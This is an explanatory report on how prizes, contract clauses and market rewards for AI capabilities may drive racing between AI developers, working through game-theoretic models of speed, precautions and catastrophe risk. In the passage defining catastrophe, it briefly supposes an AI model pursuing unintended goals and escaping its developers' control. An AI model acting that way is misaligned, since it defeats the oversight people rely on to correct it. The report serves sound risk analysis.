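# Financial incentives for AI capabilities and their effect on racing

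## What counts as a reward for an AI capability, and what counts as a race?

Financial incentives for AI capabilities are payments that depend on an AI system being able to do something. The ARC Prize is a simple example. On 11 June 2024, Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, and François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, offered more than $1 million in prizes for beating ARC-AGI, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems) that Chollet had introduced in 2019. *Communicate with animals, win millions* (Quach, 2024) explained that the tasks are visual puzzles that are easy for people but were hard for the AI systems of the time. The best score was then 34%. A grand prize of $500,000 would go to a system that could solve 85% of the tasks, and winners had to publish their methods.

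Knoop and Chollet intended the prize money to speed up research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, although definitions differ. ARC Prize (2024) listed its goals as getting more people to work on frontier AGI research, establishing a well-known measure of progress, and solving the benchmark.

Other researchers regard speed as the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. The winner in their model gains an advantage rather than prize money, but a cash reward for finishing first could have the same effect. That would depend on the kind of reward and how competitors respond to it.

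### Four kinds of reward

Announced prizes are the easiest kind of reward to recognise. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a literature review by Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) for the research group Rethink Priorities, distinguishes recognition prizes such as the Nobel, which honour work already done, from inducement prizes, whose sponsors promise money in advance to whoever reaches a stated goal. The National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) makes the same distinction. Of the two kinds, only inducement prizes can pay for a capability that does not yet exist. Unlike a grant-maker, who picks researchers and pays for their effort whether or not they succeed, the sponsor of an inducement prize pays only for success and need not guess who will achieve it or how.

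AI research has been the subject of such prizes before. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists the self-driving car challenge that the US military research agency DARPA held in 2004, the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings, and more than 300 active contests on the data-science site Kaggle. It also recommends new prizes of $1 million or more for 18 milestones that would benefit society. Prizes of that size can steer research as well as speed it up.

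Contract terms can also depend on a capability. For years the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest shareholder, contained an "AGI clause". According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the clause would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI created AGI, which the companies defined as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This was an unusual reward for OpenAI, since reaching AGI would have let it keep its technology to itself. The clause also left room for dispute over when AGI had arrived. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) described, an expert panel would verify AGI, and the revenue share would last until it did. Willison (2026), a programmer who collected the companies' successive statements, dates the end of the clause to 27 April 2026.

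A frontier laboratory (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) can also reward capabilities through staff pay, using bonuses for hitting a technical target and shares in the company. Shares reward a capability only indirectly, because they gain value if investors think the company's models have pulled ahead of its competitors' models.

Market revenue is the largest of the four rewards, and it exists without anyone announcing it. A better model attracts customers and investors. The Irish Times put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in April 2026. A valuation is not a payment for one capability, but it indicates how much money depends on staying near the front.

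Only some of that money gives companies a reason to compete. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two payments in his model of competing laboratories. Each laboratory keeps its enterprise value whoever leads the market, while only the winner receives a further commercial prize. In his main scenario, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, a share he assumes rather than measures. The distinction is useful for thinking about any of these rewards, because a payment gives two companies a reason to compete only if one collecting it means the other misses it.

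### First to finish, or best by a deadline

Two prizes of the same size for the same capability can put different pressure on entrants. The National Research Council's *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) divides prize contests into those that stay open until someone reaches a defined objective and those that reward the best entry within a set period. The Kremer Prizes in aviation were open-ended. The Loebner Prize, an early AI contest, gave an award each year to the computer whose answers seemed most human.

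A *first-to-finish* prize goes to the first entrant to reach a fixed goal, so speed decides the winner. If one team could finish in March and suspects that a rival could finish in April, five weeks of extra testing might cost it the whole prize. A *best-by-deadline* prize goes to the best entry on a fixed date. If entries close in June, a team that is ready in March gains nothing by submitting early and can spend the spring improving or checking its work. Time pressure returns as the deadline approaches, however, and any check that doesn't raise the score takes time from work that would.

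Either rule can be winner-take-all, with the whole reward going to the winner, or can spread the money over several places. Sponsors also mix the rules. The ARC Prize reserved its largest sum for a fixed score but also offered smaller progress prizes and paper awards. When nobody had reached the target score after three months, the organisers raised the grand prize to $600,000, according to ARC Prize's *3 month update* (2024).

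The market for AI follows neither rule exactly. It has no closing date, and the first company to arrive may lose its customers to a later model. Gan represents this with a number he calls contest sensitivity, which measures how strongly a head start raises a competitor's chance of winning. At zero, the winner is random and speed gives no advantage, while at very high values the first to arrive is almost certain to win.

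### Race, precautions and catastrophe

In this report, a race is a competition in which each developer gains by reaching a capability before its rivals and changes how fast or how carefully it works because of them. Several companies can therefore work on the same technology without racing. A company that would have trained the same model on the same date without rivals is not racing, even if it works fast.

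Statements by their chief executives offer some evidence that the leading companies respond to one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would support pausing as long as all his competitors did the same. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These remarks commit neither man to anything, but they are what one would expect from people who are moving faster than they would choose to if the others slowed down.

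A race in this sense can have no finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. *To regulate or not* (2019) models something closer to the everyday idea of a race, with developers competing to be the first to complete a set number of steps.

Precautions are testing, safety research and restraint, which lower the chance of harm but take time or resources. Armstrong and his co-authors represent them all with a single number, the safety level *s*, which each team sets between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team with capability *c* scores *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Lowering *s* therefore improves a team's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it wins.

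Developers can be careless in more than one way. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Gan instead fixes safety research at 5% of each laboratory's computing power and lets the laboratories choose only how hard they push capability research. They can still arrive too early, before safety research has had enough months to accumulate, so their only available precaution is to slow down.

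*Catastrophe* here means a disaster that harms every firm, including those that did not cause it. Gan defines it as a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, which he interprets as a model pursuing goals that its developers did not intend and escaping their control. If it happens at one laboratory, it destroys the value of all of them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the disaster permanently ends every firm's profits. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

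*To regulate or not* instead assumes that the risk is personal, so a setback falls on the developer that behaved unsafely. This is closer to ordinary business risk, and a developer that expects to suffer all the harm from its own carelessness has a good reason to be careful. Harm to others is the graver worry. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger that a developer creates for others and therefore ignores.

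Catastrophe here means a loss of control over an AI system, or a disaster that harms people outside the contest. The second part is somewhat broader than what the models include. Gan's payoffs cover only the laboratories' own stakes, so even the pace that is best for the laboratories as a group could be too fast for the public.

### The claim in four links

The claim that paying for AI capabilities makes a catastrophe more likely is really several claims:

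1. Money raises effort.
2. Effort brings the capability sooner.
3. Rivalry for the money reduces precautions.
4. Fewer precautions, or less time, raise the chance of catastrophe.

Each of these links can fail while the others hold, and harm does not require all of them. Money could do harm by bringing a capability sooner, which would shorten the time for safety research, even if no developer became less careful. It could also do harm by leading rival developers to drop precautions, even if the capability arrived no sooner.

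The first link depends on *additionality*, the effort or speed that a reward causes beyond what would have happened without it. Paying a company for work it had already scheduled adds nothing, however impressive the result. The National Research Council warned that a prize too small relative to the cost of competing attracts nobody. Kudymowa and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the amount of cash and innovative activity, and few studies with a convincing estimate of what would have happened otherwise. However, in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the prize's organisers list at least seven efforts to beat the benchmark by organisations with more than $1 million in funding, and say they were surprised that start-ups had changed their plans to attempt it. This is some evidence for the first link, though it cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the publicity.

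More effort does not necessarily bring a capability sooner. An oversized prize can draw in many teams that duplicate one another's work, as the National Research Council also noted. Or the effort may go to the wrong target. Quach reports doubt that an algorithm for solving ARC's puzzles would be useful in healthcare or science. If it would not be, a great deal of work could produce little beyond a high score.

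Rivalry reduces precautions only where dropping them helps someone win. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that do not know their own or one another's capabilities choose total safety if winning depends enough on skill and little on risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even when the risk to themselves was at its highest. But the game gave unsafe play a built-in advantage, and a puzzle contest may offer no comparable shortcut.

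The last link is nearly true by definition for precautions, but less certain for time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave the world less time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and would draw resources away from safety research. Gan's model, however, separates the danger of training a stronger model from the ongoing danger of having a model in use. If only the second danger existed, and it stayed constant at every level of capability, slower development would increase risk by adding months of exposure. In his main scenario, both dangers are present and slower development is much safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find another exception. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms.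 With few competitors, extra resources can increase safety as well as speed.

A reward can also encourage speed without creating rivalry. If a sponsor promised $1 million to *every* developer whose system passed a test by the end of the year, each would have a reason to hurry, but none would lose anything when another succeeded. Gan's model includes a similar case, in which a lottery decides who wins the commercial prize. Laboratories still want their profits sooner rather than later, and each still ignores part of the danger it creates for the others. They therefore go faster than they would under a common rule, but far more slowly than when a head start helps them win.

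### Three positions

One position is that paying for a capability feeds a race, because it gives an advantage to whoever arrives first and everyone else must then speed up or lose. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a market can grow so crowded that firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. On this view, adding a reward for the winner would make the racing in such a market worse.

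Knoop and Chollet took nearly the opposite view in 2024. They held that progress towards AGI had stalled, that the large companies had stopped publishing their best ideas, and that regulators were considering obstacles to research because they mistakenly assumed AGI was imminent. They argued that open research would produce new ideas faster and spread them more evenly between small and large companies. According to Sequoia Capital's *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, Knoop has also suggested that solving the benchmark could lead to more trustworthy AI.

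That position combines two separate proposals, faster progress and open progress. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, the laboratories would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead. He adds that in practice laboratories publish late and incompletely, and that their findings also reach foreign rivals. Even so, a person could accept Knoop and Chollet's case for openness and reject their case for speed.

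The remaining position is that small rewards change almost nothing. A million dollars is very little beside OpenAI's valuation, and *ARC Prize 2024* concedes that progress prizes would not persuade venture-funded start-ups or large corporate laboratories to share their work. This objection to the first link applies only to modest prizes, so someone can hold it and still believe that market rewards are driving a dangerous race.

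## Why might a larger prize make developers hurry and take less care?

Economists studied how prizes affect speed long before AI companies existed, usually with patents as the example. When several firms work on the same invention, the first to finish gets the patent and the others get nothing for the money they spent. A patent is thus a winner-take-all prize, except that the winner receives monopoly profits instead of cash.

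### Patent races

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race between identical firms in which the first to finish wins a prize. Each firm chooses how much to spend at the start, and its finishing date is random. Spending more makes an early finish more likely, though beyond some point each extra dollar helps less. Every firm spends up to the point where another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings. If the prize grows, each small gain in the chance of winning is worth more, so each firm spends more.

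In a made-up example, doubling a firm's speed takes four times the money, and delay doesn't reduce the prize's value. Two firms competing for $100 million would each spend $12.5 million. If the prize doubled, each would spend $25 million, and the expected wait for the invention would fall by about 29%. Five firms competing for the original $100 million would each spend only $8 million, but together they would spend $40 million, and the expected wait would be half as long as with two firms. Loury shows more generally that with more rivals, each firm spends less but the invention arrives sooner.

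Loury also found that the firms spend more than would be best for them as a group. A firm raises its own chance of winning partly by lowering its rivals' chances, and it doesn't take their loss into account. Too many firms also enter the race. When research becomes more efficient with scale, at least at first, firms keep entering until none expects a profit.

This kind of waste doesn't always justify a smaller prize. The calculation assumes that the prize equals the full value of the invention. If a vaccine is worth far more to the public than its patent earns, the extra hurry may be worthwhile. A smaller prize makes more sense when an invention endangers outsiders, because firms don't count all the harm that outsiders could suffer from the hurry.

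Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also concluded that competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society. They added that a monopolist may find it worthwhile to act before potential competitors do, so even a firm with no current rival may have a reason to hurry. They wrote that research in such a market can be too fast and yet involve too little risk-taking. "Risk" here seems to mean trying approaches that will probably fail, not endangering people.

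Patent-race theory gives a reason to expect that a larger prize brings more effort and an earlier result. It can't show whether firms would also take less care, because Loury's model doesn't include precautions.

### A race in which care costs speed

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and it then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Three other numbers determine how much safety the teams choose.

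The first variable, *n*, is the number of teams. The second, *μ*, measures the importance of capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and a team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. If *μ* is 10, the teams usually differ so much in capability that taking fewer precautions rarely changes who wins. If *μ* is 0.1, capability hardly matters and the least careful team will probably win.

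The third number is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as there is no disaster, while if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. With nothing to tell them apart, all the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

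- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the winning project succeeds with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success by *e*. The expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

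*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

This holds when *μ* is less than *en*. If *μ* is larger, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* = 1, it comes to:

| Number of teams | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

These percentages show how sharply the result can change. Halving enmity removes the danger entirely for two teams but leaves most of it for ten. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the true value of *μ* or *e*.

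### Where prize money would enter

In the formula, enmity (*e*) is only the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds in its place, so it can include missing out on money. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss cash prizes, but one is easy to add. Suppose a sponsor pays the winner *P* if its project succeeds, in units where the team already values success at 1. The team now stands to lose *e* + *P* out of a total of 1 + *P*, so enmity becomes (*e* + *P*)/(1 + *P*).

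In the model, five teams with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1 have a 60% chance of disaster. A prize that adds a tenth to the value of success raises *e* to about 0.55 and the chance of disaster to 63%. A prize that doubles the value of success raises the chance of disaster to 73%, while one that adds a millionth changes almost nothing. If *e* is already 1, no prize makes a difference, because the teams are already racing as hard as the model allows.

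The effect also depends on when the sponsor pays. In that calculation, the winner loses the prize if there is a disaster, which gives it some reason to be careful. If the sponsor instead pays as soon as a developer wins, and the winner keeps the money whatever happens next, the prize worth a tenth of success raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%, rather than to 63%. Prizes for AI capabilities look more like this second kind, since judges can check a score in a day but may not learn for years whether the system was safe.

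### Knowing where the others stand

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams make worse decisions when they know more. For two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows any capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is careless only if every team is weak. This becomes very unlikely as *μ* grows. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens much more often.

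However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and the importance of capability are both low. With five teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 72% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when knowledge is private and capability matters a lot. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. Disaster is never more likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they have either kind of knowledge.

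All of this assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and applied it to two states developing a dangerous military technology. Their new number, "decisiveness", plays the same role as Gan's contest sensitivity. In their formula, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time if decisiveness is 6 and 99% if it is 50.

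Greater sensitivity usually means more danger, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. At very low sensitivity, neither state takes any risk. Sensitivity also determines when public knowledge is harmful. In the main example, public knowledge is the more dangerous kind above a sensitivity of about 6 and the safer kind below it. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close take less care, and the second effect is larger only when a small lead is nearly decisive. This is a concern for sponsors of first-to-finish prizes, because such a rule makes small leads decisive and a public leaderboard shows every entrant how close the others are.

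Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which both the winner's and the loser's tests can cause a disaster. These races become riskier as the loser's share of the danger grows, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. Prize contests can have many losers, all running their own experiments.

Their historical cases fit the model but were chosen as illustrations, so they don't test it. One is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States stopped publishing, spent heavily and went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Another case is the missile race of the 1950s.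 The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had four.

A state that is behind in a race can be the dangerous one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close, it takes the risk, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. In the same model, safety research that makes a risky technology somewhat safer can tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have waited, which can cancel the improvement or even reverse it.

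### What a second prize does

Paying for partial success as well might make a winner-take-all race less intense. Economists study this with all-pay contests, in which everyone pays to take part whether or not they win. A simple version for AGI works as follows.

Each team decides how much to invest, *x*. Its chance of building a dominant AGI is *a* × *x*/(*b* + *x* + the rival's investment). Here *a* is the best chance the team could ever have with its present knowledge, and *b* is the difficulty of the research. Each unit of investment costs *c*, which now stands for cost rather than capability. AGI is worth 1 to the winner. The teams want the best possible chance of winning, not the most profit, and keep investing as long as they expect to break even. A team with no active rival breaks even when *b* + *x* = *a*/*c*, so it invests

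*ρ* = *a*/*c* − *b*.

With *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, the team invests 0.2 and has a 20% chance of building AGI.

Suppose the team can also win a second prize, worth *α* = 0.2, for an advanced system that falls short of dominance. If its best possible chance of ending up with that lesser result is *d* = 0.5, the second prize adds *α* × *d* = 0.1 to the expected reward, so the team replaces *a* with 0.4 in the formula for investment. It invests 0.3 instead of 0.2, and its chance of building AGI rises to 22.5%. The second prize makes AGI more likely because the same research serves both goals. Raising the main prize by a third would have had the same effect.

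In this model, only the team with the highest *ρ* takes part, whereas Loury's has many entrants. If the leader invests 0.2, a rival whose *ρ* is 0.15 can't break even on any investment and stays out. Teams tied for the highest *ρ* may all take part, but their combined investment is still only *ρ*. If the model is right, the number of serious competitors for AGI should stay small.

That depends heavily on what the leader wants, though. If the leader maximised profit, it would invest only about 0.07 when alone, and the weaker rival would find it worthwhile to enter. The second prize would still speed things up, raising a lone profit-maximiser's chance of AGI from about 13% to 15%.

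The second prize seems to support two conflicting policies. If AGI is dangerous and a second prize makes it more likely, public control becomes more urgent. But a government might also offer second prizes to make competing more expensive, reduce the number of teams and get better work from those that remain. The equations give little support to this second policy. They contain no term for safety, so extra investment makes both harmful and harmless AGI more likely. A second prize also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of teams, because it raises *ρ* for every team that might win it, and the weaker teams had already dropped out.

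The two can fit together if the government pays the second prize only for systems that meet safety requirements. The requirements would then improve safety and the prize would only get teams to accept them, so the government would be paying for safe conduct, which is a different proposal from paying runners-up.

### A race with many steps

Developers in these models make one choice and wait for the result. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts instead divided the race into many steps, with some income at each step and a much larger prize at the end. A safe developer pays for precautions at every step. An unsafe one skips them and moves *k* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. Some developers always act safely, some never do, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Developers change strategy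 by imitating those who earn more, rather than by working out which strategy is best.

In a race where the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it, and get it *k* times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. The pair therefore does better by being safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*k*. Safe behaviour tends to spread by imitation only if *p* is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*k*), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

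If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, carelessness spreads even though both developers would be better off if they were both careful. This range is wider with more than two developers, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

Neither threshold depends on the size of the prize. Once the prize outweighs everything else, making it larger changes nothing. Before that point, its effect depends on the prize per step compared with ordinary income. In simulations with a 60% chance of a setback, unsafe developers took over when the race was short, but safe strategies prevailed when the same prize took very many steps to reach.

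Suppose nobody monitors the developers. With the model's example payoffs and no final prize, always acting safely beats never doing so if the probability of a setback is above 64%. With a very large prize, that threshold rises to 78%. At a setback probability of 70%, adding a very large prize therefore changes the behaviour that spreads from safe to unsafe.

In the model, unsafe development is the better outcome below 33%, and encouraging risk is the better policy in some very long races. Both conclusions are based only on the developers' gains and losses. The results still hold when a setback also affects rival developers, but a disaster that affects the public would need a separate calculation.

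### What nobody has measured

Armstrong and colleagues and Han and his co-authors both assume in their models that skipping precautions makes a developer faster by a known amount. If speed also wins the prize, it is unsurprising that a larger prize leads to less care. The agreement between these models is therefore weak evidence, because the result depends largely on an assumption they share. That assumption may well hold for a months-long safety test before a launch, but it may not hold for checks that catch a faulty training run early, which could save time. A prize for a system that has to work reliably might even encourage some precautions.

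The models also depend on numbers that nobody has. Han and his co-authors built a model because, they say, data on the AI race are hard to come by. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that contest sensitivity is difficult to quantify. Enmity would be no easier to measure, since that requires knowing how a laboratory ranks its own success, a rival's success and a catastrophe.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume in their model that every team knows exactly how much danger it adds by cutting *s*, and accepts that danger. Real developers may disagree about whether there is any danger at all. A team that believes its system is safe will skip precautions even without a prize. A team that thinks disaster is likely may refuse to compete however large the prize, which would leave the money to the less worried team.

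## How much speed and danger do recent models attribute to the prize for coming first?

Gan calculated how fast competing laboratories would go, using assumed or fitted values for how much a head start helps a laboratory and how much danger each month saved adds. In his main scenario, three laboratories get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a head start brought no advantage, they would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%.

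The takeoff period begins with an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, and keeps the share it chooses for capability research fixed throughout. Progress accelerates because computing power doubles every six months and better models help with the research. At full speed, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes about three. Gan assigns three-quarters of the danger to those last three months.

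### The price of a month's delay

Gan measures danger as hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened already. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year, which means roughly an 11% chance of catastrophe in that year.

Suppose that one more month of delay at every laboratory would reduce total hazard by *V*. There are *N* laboratories, and each one's models account for an equal share of the danger. A laboratory that delays alone therefore reduces total hazard by only *V*/*N*, and it pays for the delay in two ways:

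- It receives its payoff a month later. This costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%.
- It becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. This costs it *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of its expected payoff. Here *κ* (kappa) is contest sensitivity, and *π* (pi) is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. The rest of the stake is the enterprise value that each of them keeps whoever wins.

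The laboratory accepts the delay only if the reduction in hazard is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying everything by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. With three laboratories, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = ½, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. At this value of *κ*, a laboratory one year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three were level.

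A rule that set the same pace for every laboratory would lower the hurdle to *r*, or 0.25%. The laboratories would then take into account all the danger they create, and none would fall behind another by waiting.

At full speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 75%. Racing laboratories would refuse a month's delay unless it removed at least 8.3% of the hazard, which would lower that chance to about 73%. Under a common rule, they would accept a month's delay to lower the chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

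### What the prize adds

In the main scenario, the prize is worth three times the enterprise value of one laboratory. The combined enterprise value of the three laboratories therefore equals the prize, so *π* is one half. Halving the prize would lower *π* to one third and the hurdle to about 5.75%. The hurdle falls by less than half because the total stake also shrinks and because 0.75 percentage points of the hurdle don't depend on the prize.

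Gan doesn't report the effect of halving the prize, but he reports cases on either side of it. A hurdle of 5.0% gives a takeoff period of about 28 months and a 53% chance of catastrophe, while one of about 6.8% gives 22 months and 66%, so halving the prize would give results between these. Tripling it would raise the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 81%, because the laboratories would soon be spending everything on capability research except the fixed 5% they spend on safety.

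Gan compares racing laboratories with laboratories under a common rule to find out how much of the danger comes from the prize. The racing laboratories differ in that they compete for the prize and each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others (the hazard externality). Gan removes these two differences one at a time.

| | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
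|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share he reports. The other figures are his.

A common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone would achieve 63 of those points, or 91% of the reduction. If each laboratory already counted all the danger from its own research, removing the contest would achieve only the last 27 points, or 39%. The two shares average about 65%.

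The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private reason for hurrying, including the prize. Either cause alone leads to fairly slow development, so quoting the 91% alone as the prize's share of the blame would be misleading.

A common rule this strict would nearly halt capability research, which would get 0.06% of computing power for nearly six years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, even the best version would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

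### Where the numbers come from

The 18-month figure is an input to the model. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and assumed that laboratories moving at that speed devote half their computing power to capability research. He then chose the value of *κ* that would make racing laboratories devote exactly that share.

Any hurry that discounting and the hazard externality can't explain therefore counts as an effect of the prize in his model. Real laboratories might also hurry because they distrust a foreign rival or doubt that their systems are dangerous, and *κ* would include the effect of those motives too. The fit also can't separate contest sensitivity from the size of the prize, because only *κ* times *π* affects the result. Gan acknowledges this, and he therefore had to assume the prize's share before he could calculate *κ*.

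The 75% is also the AI Futures Project's judgement. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order, and 44% on average. At 15%, it explains at most 35%. At about 12%, it explains nothing, because a month's delay would prevent so little harm that laboratories would go this fast without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, but argues that the chance should be higher for an all-out takeoff than for AI in general.

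The case against the prize is strongest for people who think AI development is very dangerous. People who think the danger is small have little reason to blame the prize for it, at least based on this model.

The length of the takeoff period matters less. With a full-speed takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, and *κ* refitted, removing the contest first still achieves 65 of the 71 percentage points that a common rule would.

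### The White House Accord

Gan applied his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to have internal controls to monitor its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

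Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because a laboratory would gain as much from speeding up as before. It could still reduce the danger if the audits led to more safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Racing laboratories would undo part of the benefit by using all their remaining computing power for capability research and none to serve customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

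This conclusion assumes that audits never delay anything. If an auditor's findings persuaded a company to hold back an AI model, the accord would slow that company down, and Gan's model cannot represent this.

A pledge by one company to slow down would also achieve fairly little in the model. If one company cut its capability research to 0.06% of computing power, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. With a smaller prize, the rivals might even respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

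Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such pledges. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three authors work, they find that competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to safer and slower development. In both models restraint can spread to rivals, though in Gan's main scenario it doesn't spread far.

### When danger discourages racing

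Competitors might slow down without any rule if the danger they share is large enough. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied this possibility for the research organisation RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They modelled two states that each choose between normal and accelerated development of AGI, which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

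The state that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state still comes first with probability *x*, less than one half. If either state accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected damage from misuse, loss of control or conflict.

When its rival is going at normal speed, a state that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, each state prefers to accelerate only if it expects the other to. This is a coordination problem, which trust can solve.

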